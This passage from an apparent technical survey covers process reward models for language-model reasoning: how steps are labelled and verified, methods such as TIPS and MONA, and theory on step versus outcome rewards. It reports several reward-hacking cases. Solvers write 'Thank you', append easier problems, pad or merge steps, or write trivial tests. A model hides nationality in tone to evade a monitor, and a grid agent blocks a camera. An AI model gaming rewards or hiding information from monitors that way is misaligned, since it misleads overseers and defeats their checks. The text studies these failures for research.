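The human labels produced the best error finder from the smallest dataset. They cover only MATH problems, but their advantage was largest on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels scored 50.7, against 19.4 for the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels. The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and model judgements is the cleanest because both label the same solutions, while PRM800K differs in its problems and solutions as well as its labels.

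Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the last three rows in the opposite order. The team attributes this to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed working. Best-of-8 counts these solutions as correct, so a PRM that rightly gives one a low score gains no accuracy and may lose some. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over its four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Several published PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mostly checking the answer.

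The reversal is slight. Those three PRMs scored within one point of each other on best-of-8, and a simple majority vote beat all of them with 66.2%. The table shows more clearly that best-of-8 barely separates PRMs that differ greatly in their ability to find errors. Conversely, the survey by Liu and colleagues warns that accuracy at judging solutions may not predict how useful a reward model is for selection, search or training. Measuring right answers makes sense for someone who only wants right answers, but it gives poor evidence that the reasoning is sound.

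Zhang and colleagues filtered their data, keeping a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the model judgements. They then applied the filter to 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million. On the filtered data, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. Requiring more than one successful completion before labelling a step correct made the PRM worse, probably because completers often fail to reach the right answer on difficult problems even when they start from a correct step.

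The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat the majority vote on all seven best-of-8 benchmarks. Automatic labelling can therefore produce a good error finder if a second method checks its labels. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found this PRM the strongest overall in its ProcessBench comparison. A PRM trained for the same paper on unfiltered pseudo-labels scored very poorly.

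### Verifiers that write out their checking

All these PRMs are discriminative, which means they read a step and output a number without first writing out a calculation to check it. An ordinary language model can write out its checks when prompted to review a solution line by line. Zheng and colleagues tested a range of models this way on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model with no special training as a verifier, scored 87.9, while the best PRM scored 56.5. However, size and reasoning ability mattered a great deal, and several prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored below 20.

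GenPRM and ThinkPRM are PRMs trained to work in this way. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes GenPRM as writing a rationale before it labels a step, so that it identifies the error as well as scoring the step. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), both PRMs learned from rationales written by reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters and filtered using Monte Carlo estimates or human step labels. A 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 77.6 on ProcessBench and a 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scores 59.1. So writing out the check does not guarantee a good result, and the extra text makes these verifiers slower.

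A written check can also test whether evidence supports a step, which mathematics does not need. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier for question answering with a search engine. It judges whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. They label every step, including those after an error, because a model that has searched for the wrong thing can recover with a better query.

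### TIPS: learning to check steps from the outcome alone

Fan and colleagues asked whether a verifier could learn to check steps without any step labels. Their method, TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision), appeared in September 2026. The verifier reads a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, writes out its checking, labels each paragraph 1 or 0, and judges whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that judgment is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the paragraph labels.

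Training uses GRPO, so the reward or penalty for the verdict also applies to the written check and the paragraph labels. If careful checking tends to produce right verdicts, training will make careful checking more common.

In one of the team's examples, the problem is to compute 0 raised to a very large positive power. The candidate solution cites the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1, and answers 1. The rule is true but doesn't apply, because 0 is the base here, not the exponent. A verifier that notices this will reject the answer and earn the reward, while one that checks only whether the rule is true will probably accept it.

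The flawed pens trace is a harder case for the method. Its final answer, 30, is right, so a verifier that misses both errors gets the reward. A verifier that catches them gets the reward only if it still judges 30 to be correct, rather than inferring from the bad working that the answer must be wrong.

#### The information bound

The team supports the idea with a result from information theory. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty about a variable in bits, and mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $R$ be the verifier's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, $Z$ its written check, $D$ whether the solution's outcome is correct, and $\mathbf{Y}$ the true labels of the steps.

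The proof has two parts. If the verifier's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, a standard result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about the outcome can remain after the check. The check must have supplied the rest:

$$I(Z; D \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e),$$

where $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $P_e$. Next, the chain rule for mutual information connects the outcome to the steps. Information about the outcome must also be information about the steps, apart from whatever the step labels leave undecided:

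$$I(Z; D \mid R) \le I(Z; \mathbf{Y} \mid R) + H(D \mid \mathbf{Y}, R).$$

Together they give

$$I(Z; \mathbf{Y} \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid \mathbf{Y}, R).$$

Suppose half the solutions are correct and the verifier cannot distinguish them from the incorrect ones before it writes. The first term is then 1 bit. If its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the third term is 0, and the written check must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If someone who knew every step label would still misjudge the outcome 10% of the time, the third term is also 0.47 bits, and the lower bound falls to 0.06 bits.

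The bound therefore weakens when the verifier can guess the outcome without writing, when training doesn't make its verdicts accurate, or when sound steps often lead to bad outcomes or unsound steps to good ones. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may not be able to express what it needs as a faithful step-by-step check.

Even at its strongest, the bound does not guarantee that a verifier can locate an error. When the steps determine the outcome, knowing that a solution is wrong gives some information about the steps, since at least one must be false, but it does not identify which one. Evidence that TIPS learns to find the right step therefore has to come from experiments.

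#### What the experiments found

Fan and colleagues used TIPS to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that reasons at length before answering. They made a single pass over 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each labelled only by outcome, and the model's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. They compare this with 28.9 for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K. Those PRMs started from an older model and do not write out their checks. The newer model already scored higher than both before TIPS training, so TIPS accounts for only part of the difference.

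A closer comparison uses a sister model that does not reason at such length. It scored 77.7 when trained with TIPS and 61.7 when the team trained it with SCAN, a recent Monte Carlo method. Two earlier ways of deriving step scores from outcome labels reached only 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions. TIPS also beat larger models without verifier training, including GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but did not reach o1-mini's 87.9.

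Removing the written check nearly eliminated the benefit. When the sister model output only labels, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The gain also did not come simply from the model getting better at mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems gave the same model higher scores on two competitions than TIPS did, but left it at 62.8 on ProcessBench.

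One of the predicted failures occurred with an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under TIPS, it quickly got better at judging outcomes, but its score for finding errors peaked early and then fell. The team suspects the model learned a shortcut for guessing whether a solution was wrong. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and kept its gains.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the sister model's checks of 60 solutions. The model located the first error in 47 and explained it accurately in 38 of those. In the other nine, it identified the right step but gave a wrong or inadequate reason, which would still count as a success on ProcessBench.

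After TIPS, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 25 points higher at detecting errors on ProcessBench, but it was hardly better at choosing among eight solutions. It chose correctly 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% after, compared with 67.8% for a majority vote.

### Checking the steps of agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a company's booking system. Unlike a mistake in a calculation, an agent's mistake can be impossible to undo, such as an email sent to the wrong person. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 attempts at agent tasks, with 8,509 steps in total. The tasks involve answering questions that need several searches, researching on the web, calling software functions, and serving customers under a company's rules.

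People labelled each step +1 if it was correct and made progress, −1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little. A web page that fails to load is a typical 0, because the agent could not have known it would fail. Every step that depends on an error is also −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77, much higher than DeepMind's 0.34. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have helped them agree, but a separate group working without suggestions still matched 84% of the final labels.

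The best of 20 models, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8% of attempts. The models tended to label steps correct and often misjudged neutral steps, whose value may only become clear later, such as when an agent needs a search result that had looked useless.

TIPS helped less here. The team trained on 2,905 attempts drawn from the same four sources as the benchmark, after removing tasks that closely matched its test cases. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points, though one of them got worse on the question-answering tasks. These results are consistent with the third term of the bound. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, which may leave no false step for a verifier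 to find. Judging the outcome correctly then teaches the verifier little about the individual steps.

### Using step verdicts while a model works

Step verdicts can still improve the choice among an agent's completed attempts. Fan and colleagues had several models judge eight attempts at each web research task. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, choosing by its verdict on the outcome alone gave 56.6% accuracy. Using step verdicts to choose among the attempts it judged successful raised accuracy to 64.2%. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, which would make the improvement four tasks.

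Unlike best-of-N, a search uses the verdicts before the model has finished, so they change what the later steps build on. In the simplest form, which Liu and colleagues describe as a tree, the model writes several versions of the next step, a verifier scores them, and the program extends only the best. On the pens problem, the model might propose "3 × 12 = 36", "3 × 12 = 34" and "3 + 12 = 15", and the program would drop the last two before the model wrote a second line. DeepMind's third filter built its training solutions in a similar way.

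A program can also search by revising a group of complete solutions. In each round, the verifier scores all of them, the program replaces some low scorers with copies of high scorers, and a model rewrites the steps that the verifier marked as wrong. The program usually keeps a rewrite only if its score is higher. Occasionally keeping a lower-scoring rewrite lets the search recover when the verifier has misjudged a step, and a limit on copies prevents one solution from filling the group. Unlike a majority vote, this method can preserve a correct solution that appears in only one sample in ten. It can also spread an error that the verifier misses, because the program copies whatever scores well.

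Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. This is a weakness when the goal is to find errors, but it can be an advantage in search, where a program has to choose which partial solution to extend. If the model usually repairs "3 × 12 = 34" later, a search guided by the chance of success may reasonably keep a solution containing that step, while one guided by the correctness of each step will drop it. The first search may find more right answers, but its traces will contain more false steps.

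## Step scores as the reward in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking is a much greater risk when a PRM trains the solver than when it only selects solutions. Suppose one solution in a thousand contains a trick that earns an undeservedly high score. Best-of-8 selection will encounter the trick less than 1% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the trick earns an above-average reward whenever it appears, so each update makes it more likely, and eventually most solutions may contain it. As the solver changes, the PRM also has to score text that looks less and less like its training data.

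### Assigning credit to steps

A PRM gives each step a score, but a step may also deserve credit or blame for what comes after it. Training assigns each step a number, called its return, and makes the step more likely if the return is higher than a baseline, such as an average over other attempts.

If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ in a solution of $n$ steps, the usual return for step $t$ is the sum of its own score and all later ones,

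$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i,$$

often with a discount on scores further ahead. The process version of GRPO uses a sum like this. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose using the minimum instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score,

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one led up to it, so they share the penalty, while steps after it cannot affect the minimum. Taking the minimum also matches best-of-N selection, which commonly uses the lowest step score. A simpler option is to use only each step's own score as its return, $G_t = r_t$.

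The table shows these returns for a four-step solution whose third step is wrong.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score, which is also the own-score return | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum, with four trivial steps added at the end | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Minimum, with or without the added steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

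Adding four trivial steps that score 0.9 each, such as restatements of the question, raises the solution's total from 2.9 to 6.5. It also raises the return of the wrong step from 1.1 to 4.7, which is higher than the return of any step in the shorter solution. Averaging the scores reduces the gain from padding but does not remove it, since the mean still rises from 0.73 to 0.81, while the minimum score stays at 0.2.

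On this scale, taking the minimum gives the wrong third step a higher reward (0.2) than the correct fourth step (0). Cheng and colleagues avoid this because their PRM gives bad steps negative scores, which makes 0 neutral.

If each step's return is only its own score, padding does not change the return of any other step. However, the second step still gets 0.9 even if its method made the error in the third step likely. This reward also gives a policy little incentive to attempt a hard step that might score 0.2 when it can always write a trivial one that scores 0.9. This form can train a good solver only if each step's score already reflects how useful the step will be later.

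### Training on the sum and on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on OpenAI's human step labels and used its scores to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. To approximate the minimum, they replace each score with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i,$$

which gives low scores most of the weight, and then add up the results as usual. At their setting of $T = 0.1$, the four scores in the table become about 0.001, 0.001, 0.199 and 0.001. Adding the four trivial steps raises the total only from 0.202 to 0.204.

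With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at iteration 25. By iteration 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. A nine-step solution from one run helps explain this. Its first three steps discussed how to approach the problem, and the other six carried out the solution. The sum gave the opening step an advantage of +2.54 and the first step that the PRM marked as wrong an advantage of −1.07. Repeated over many solutions, these advantages taught the model to discuss problems without solving them. The minimum form made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction (−0.32) at the step marked as wrong.

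Training on the minimum stayed stable for over 200 iterations. The same model averaged 49.3% across five benchmarks with PRM scores alone and 48.3% with final-answer checks alone. With PRM scores, it needed about 30% as many iterations as with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. A mixture of PRM scores for every problem and answer checks for a tenth of them scored highest, at 53.3%, but nearly all of that lead comes from one competition, AMC23. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averages about 46% and the other two rewards about 45%. The mixture also scored highest on the two other Qwen models.

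These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, but every run that relied on the PRM alone ended in reward hacking. At iteration 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to respond with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM's score for a step depends only on the text up to that step, so it doesn't reflect whether a solution follows a polite opening. Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't prevent this, because a response with a single harmless step scored at 0.9 receives 0.9, which is higher than the reward for any real solution that contains a doubtful step.

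Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this, since "Thank you" never matches a reference answer. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores in a mixed run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving these solutions no reward, but the model still repeated itself in ways their detector missed.

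### Exploiting how the PRM counts steps

A generative PRM can also be fooled. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one with 14 billion parameters without using answer keys. A larger model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became that step's label. The trained PRM explains and labels every step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The team tried four ways of using this output to train a 7-billion-parameter solver and recorded three exploits.

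The simplest reward was 1 if the PRM's final verdict was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". Within 50 to 100 iterations, the solver was getting nearly the maximum reward on every problem, while its test accuracy fell almost to zero. It had learned to attempt the set problem and then append a different problem that it could already solve, and the PRM judged the appended one. Training with an ORM trained on the same data also collapsed, but not until about iteration 400. Rahman and colleagues blocked the exploit by giving a reward only when a response contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

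Another reward included the share of steps marked correct,

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is the final verdict. Here the solver learned to inflate the number of steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at iteration 80 and in 39 at iteration 270, by which time it was splitting single additions into several calculations. The incentive is the same as in the earlier example. In a four-step solution with one wrong step, four trivial steps raise the share of correct steps from 3/4 to 7/8 and the reward by 0.05.

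A method the team calls selective advantage was also vulnerable. It starts from the verdict on the whole solution, but rewards only the correct steps of accepted solutions and penalises only the wrong steps of rejected ones. In principle, this stops a correct line from losing credit because of a later mistake, as happened in the pens table. But the solver learned to write ever longer solutions, and the PRM had trouble finding errors in them, so it marked few steps wrong.

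The remaining reward, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, divides each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step then earns 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution. The solver therefore put each whole solution inside a single pair of step tags. The PRM still tried to divide the text, but it usually marked the first part as correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

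When researchers label a fixed set of solutions, they decide where the steps begin and end. In these experiments the solver set those boundaries, and it produced many steps or just one, depending on which gave the higher reward. Penalties on the number of steps can remove a particular incentive, but they have to suit the reward formula, because a formula that inflates the number of steps needs the opposite correction from one that collapses them into one.

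With the safeguards in place, the PRM was a useful reward. Averaged over MATH500 and two years of the AIME, training with selective advantage gave a score of 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the PRM's overall verdict and 38% for a check against the answer key. On a wider set of six benchmarks, training with the overall verdict gave 47.4% and training with the answer key gave 43.9%.

The comparison with the answer key is weaker evidence for step rewards than it seems. The overall verdict gives every token in a solution the same credit, just as an answer check does, so any benefit from checking steps comes from how the judge reaches that verdict. The written explanations also seem to matter more than the step labels. A solver trained with a PRM that output labels without explanations averaged 34.0% on the three benchmarks, hardly better than the 33.5% with the ORM. The best evidence here for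 rewarding individual steps is therefore the further three-point gain from selective advantage.

### DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning PRMs

These experiments are relevant to DeepSeek's decision to drop PRMs while developing R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the company considered steps difficult to define and judge, and thought that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

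Defining a step is harder in training than in labelling because the solver can move the step boundaries, as it did in ScalePRM. Judging steps has become easier since early 2025, at least in mathematics, where verifiers that write out their checks now find the first error in most flawed solutions. The claim that step rewards inevitably lead to reward hacking has held up fairly well. Cheng and colleagues delayed reward hacking from iteration 25 to iteration 270 but saw it in every run without answer checks. "Inevitably" may be too strong, since ScalePRM's runs stayed stable without an answer key, though only after the team had found and blocked each exploit by hand. Both experiments used small models and fairly short training runs, and a larger run would give the policy more chances to find an exploit.

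R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for answers and format, produced traces that mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This slightly reduced performance, but the company kept it because people preferred the more readable traces. DeepSeek also returned to learned rewards in the last stage of training, using neural models of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that this was feasible only because earlier stages had already made the reasoning robust.

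### Whether learning needs step rewards at all

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon, $H$, which is the number of steps in an attempt. In principle, the factor could have been exponential. The result limits the advantage of step rewards under those conditions, whereas many researchers had assumed that step rewards make learning fundamentally easier because they help with credit assignment.

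The theorem concerns learning from a fixed set of past attempts. With outcome supervision, the learner sees only the total of the step rewards, and the method of proof is to recover the individual ones. Among a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, the learner picks the function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It can then use $\hat r$ in any algorithm that expects step rewards. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

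$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, $N$ is the number of attempts, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy.

#### The coverage assumption

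The quantity $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover the situations that the policy will meet:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\, \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $d^{\text{data}}(s,a)$ is the same probability for the policy that produced the data. If the new policy often does something that almost never occurs in the data, $C$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

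For example, a task might have ten choices between left and right, with data from random choices and a new policy that always goes left. If the state records only how many choices have been made, each "left" is twice as likely under the new policy as in the data, so $C$ is 2. The whole sequence of ten lefts is 1,024 times as likely. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on this ratio for whole sequences, which grows exponentially with the horizon. Jia and colleagues show that the analysis can depend on $C$ instead.

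The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same state. In a single attempt, a fitted reward could overrate an early step, underrate a later one by the same amount and still match the total. But if many beginnings lead to one state and many endings follow it, the data will contain many combinations of the two. Errors that cancel in one combination will not cancel in the others, unless they are nearly constant, in which case they do no harm.

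This assumption is much harder to satisfy for text. A language model's state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. In the left-or-right task, recording every past choice in the state raises $C$ from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues note, when discussing a preference-training method, that at the token level their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. The theorem still applies, and process supervision also suffers from poor coverage, but for long traces neither process nor outcome supervision gets a useful guarantee without further assumptions.

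The result also does not extend to every learner that collects its own data, as the solvers in this section do. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable conditions, but it also describes a two-step problem in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown quantities. The number of attempts needed to learn this problem grows exponentially with $d$ when learning from outcomes, but only as roughly $d^2$ with step rewards. A learner that fits a reward model before exploring can get stuck collecting uninformative attempts, although fitting the reward model first works on fixed data.

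#### Rewarding progress instead of position

Jia and colleagues also examine what kind of automatic step score makes a valid reward. Monte Carlo labels approximate what reinforcement learning calls a Q-function, $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$, the expected reward if the model takes action $a$ in state $s$ and some policy $\mu$ then finishes the task. The advantage function subtracts what $\mu$ could already expect before the step:

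$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s).$$

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start and 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 after each of four steps. The advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.7 and +0.7. They sum to 0.4, which is the improvement from 0.5 to 0.9. Four more idle steps that leave the chance at 0.9 would not change this sum, whereas a sum of Q-values would add 0.9 for each one.

The paper proves that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It also constructs a problem in which training on Q-values produces a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the full reward range. This gives a theoretical reason to avoid summing Monte Carlo scores. In practice a model has to estimate the advantages, and the guarantee weakens if those estimates are poor in states the new policy visits.

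#### What the theorem leaves out

None of this shows that training on answers produces sound reasoning. The theorem compares observing a total reward with observing the step rewards that add up to it. An answer check is not a sum of marks for correct steps, as the flawed pens trace shows, so no amount of answer data would reveal a step reward that the answers do not reflect.

Advantage rewards have a similar limit. In the example above, the step that cut the chance of success to 0.2 received a reward of −0.7, and the step that repaired the damage received +0.7. A solver that habitually writes a false line and then corrects it, or ignores it and still answers correctly, loses no reward overall.

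### Evidence that step rewards speed up learning

Denser feedback can help a particular algorithm on a limited budget, whatever the statistical limits. Cheng and colleagues' threefold reduction in iterations is one example, and Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) provide another in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, using a program instead of a PRM to compare the model's intermediate calculations with those in the written solutions. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference.

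| Reward | Correct answers on 1,319 problems, % | Sound traces on 45 problems, % |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 |
| Half and half | 57.4 | not measured |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | not measured |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 |

Accuracy was ten points higher with the process reward than with the outcome reward. One problem asks how much crepe paper is needed to go around a room 20 feet long and 15 feet wide. The model trained with the outcome reward multiplied the sides and answered 300, while the model trained with the process reward first defined the length and width, then calculated the perimeter, 70.

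This is not a clean test of the theorem, because the process reward used the reference calculations, which an outcome reward cannot reconstruct from the final numbers. The result still suggests that written solutions are worth using when they exist, at least for a small model and school arithmetic.

Only 22% of the process-only model's traces were free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, the lowest figure of any reward tested, although the paper's abstract also credits process rewards with more valid traces. The model tended to write too many steps and sometimes repeated them. Its share of steps that matched the reference was 64%, against 77% for the outcome-only model, even though its reward measured exactly this. These figures are rough because they come from only 45 problems, and Palandye and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy with the abstract. A small outcome component seems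 to have helped, since the 90–10 mixture had the soundest traces and lost less than three points of accuracy. As in the PRM experiments, rewarding steps alone improved the answers without reliably improving the reasoning.

### MONA: no reward from later steps

Training a model on the sum of its step rewards does not remove its incentive to manipulate outcomes. If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training on the sum also credits the early action with that reward, however carefully an overseer scores each step. Ought and DeepMind had hoped in 2022 that process supervision would remove this incentive.

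Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, therefore use each action's own reward and pass nothing back. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, looks at an action and estimates how useful it will be for the rest of the task. Training maximises

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval deals with the weakness of the own-score form: a hard but necessary step can earn more than a trivial one, provided the overseer can see why it is needed.

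A step here is an action followed by a response or a reward, such as a turn in a conversation, rather than a line of working. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which no single action is enough to carry out the hack. The overseer only needs to have no reason to approve of the action that sets up the hack, and does not have to recognise the hack itself.

#### Three test environments

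The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also affected the first step.

In the first environment, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It received a high measured reward but scored low on hidden, thorough tests. The MONA model received a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. The team had prompted the model to behave as a bad programmer so that it had room to learn, and this may have affected what it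 explored.

The loan environment is closer to controlling reasoning traces. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The team designed the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

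Both models avoided the monitor's penalties, but the one with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the team changed only "Welsh" to "English", it emphasised how little money was left over. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but made no difference to that of the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible from cash flow alone.

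The monitor had little influence on this. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its wording. The team thinks the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The model learned the code from the reward for the final decision.

The last environment is a grid in which an agent earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but an agent that first pushes one block in front of the camera can score twice. The team varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. The agent pushed in a single block, as intended, with MONA's horizon of one step, but learned to obstruct the camera with longer horizons.

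#### Approval must not depend on what happens next

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of approval that needed no overseer. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision model and used the accuracy of its decision as the approval. Hidden signals of nationality returned, because rewrites that conveyed nationality still led to more accurate decisions and so received more approval.

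This rules out Monte Carlo step labels as a source of approval, since they also score a step by letting a model finish the task. MONA therefore conflicts with the advantage rewards that Jia and colleagues recommend. Those rewards are attractive because they lead to the same best policy as the outcome reward. But if the outcome reward has a loophole, the best policy uses it, and advantage rewards will teach the model to use it too. Which approach makes sense depends on how much a developer trusts the outcome measure. For example, an answer key for arithmetic deserves more trust than a model's tests of its own code.

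#### Limits and costs

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognises each test input and prints the expected output. It could also flatter or mislead the overseer within one action, since it is partly rewarded for approval. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to evaluate, and more capable models may need smaller steps. Even where MONA removes the incentive to cheat, a model may still do so because of a tendency acquired in earlier training.

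MONA's drawback is that the model learns only long-term plans that its overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players took the move for a blunder and understood its strength only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In the grid environment, where the team could add errors to the approval, an agent trained with poor approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, and longer horizons made hacking more likely.

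The team did not measure this drawback on any realistic task. In 2025 it recommended that developers of current systems first improve their monitoring, and use MONA only when they cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust a monitor to catch them all.

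## Chess reasoning with claims that an engine can check

A learned step scorer misjudges some steps, and a policy trained against it tends to learn to exploit those errors. In chess, ordinary software can check much of what a player might write about a position. It can apply the rules to determine whether a move captures a piece or gives check, and an engine such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, can estimate who is winning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned these checks into a training reward in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They call the method verifiable process supervision (VPS).

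### Turning a trace into checkable claims

A program cannot easily pick claims out of free prose, so the team first taught its models a fixed layout. It fine-tuned them on 10,000 synthetic traces built from a database of Stockfish analyses. Each trace discusses the engine's three best moves in turn, then names the best one. For each move, it gives any capture, check or checkmate, a likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and a win rate. This stage teaches the models how to format their claims, but the claims can still be false.

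In one sample trace, Black is to move and the first candidate is Rxf4, a rook capture on f4. According to the trace, the move takes a pawn, White's queen may recapture, Black is about 3.20 pawns ahead, and Black's win rate is about 87.03%. The trace later concludes that Rxf4 is best. A parser finds each claim by matching stock phrases in the trace, and a verifier then scores the claim from 0 to 1.

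| Claim | What the verifier compares it with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Stockfish | 1 within 0.1 percentage points, falling to 0 at 10 |
| Advantage in pawns | Stockfish | 1 within 0.1 pawns, falling to 0 at 3; 0 for the wrong side |
| Continuation | Stockfish's best line | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the next four moves, up to the first mismatch |
| Capture | The position | 1 for the right piece and square |
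| Check | The position | 1 or 0 |
| Forced mate | Stockfish | Part credit for a nearly correct number of moves |
| Final choice | The trace's own win rates | 1 if the chosen move has the highest |

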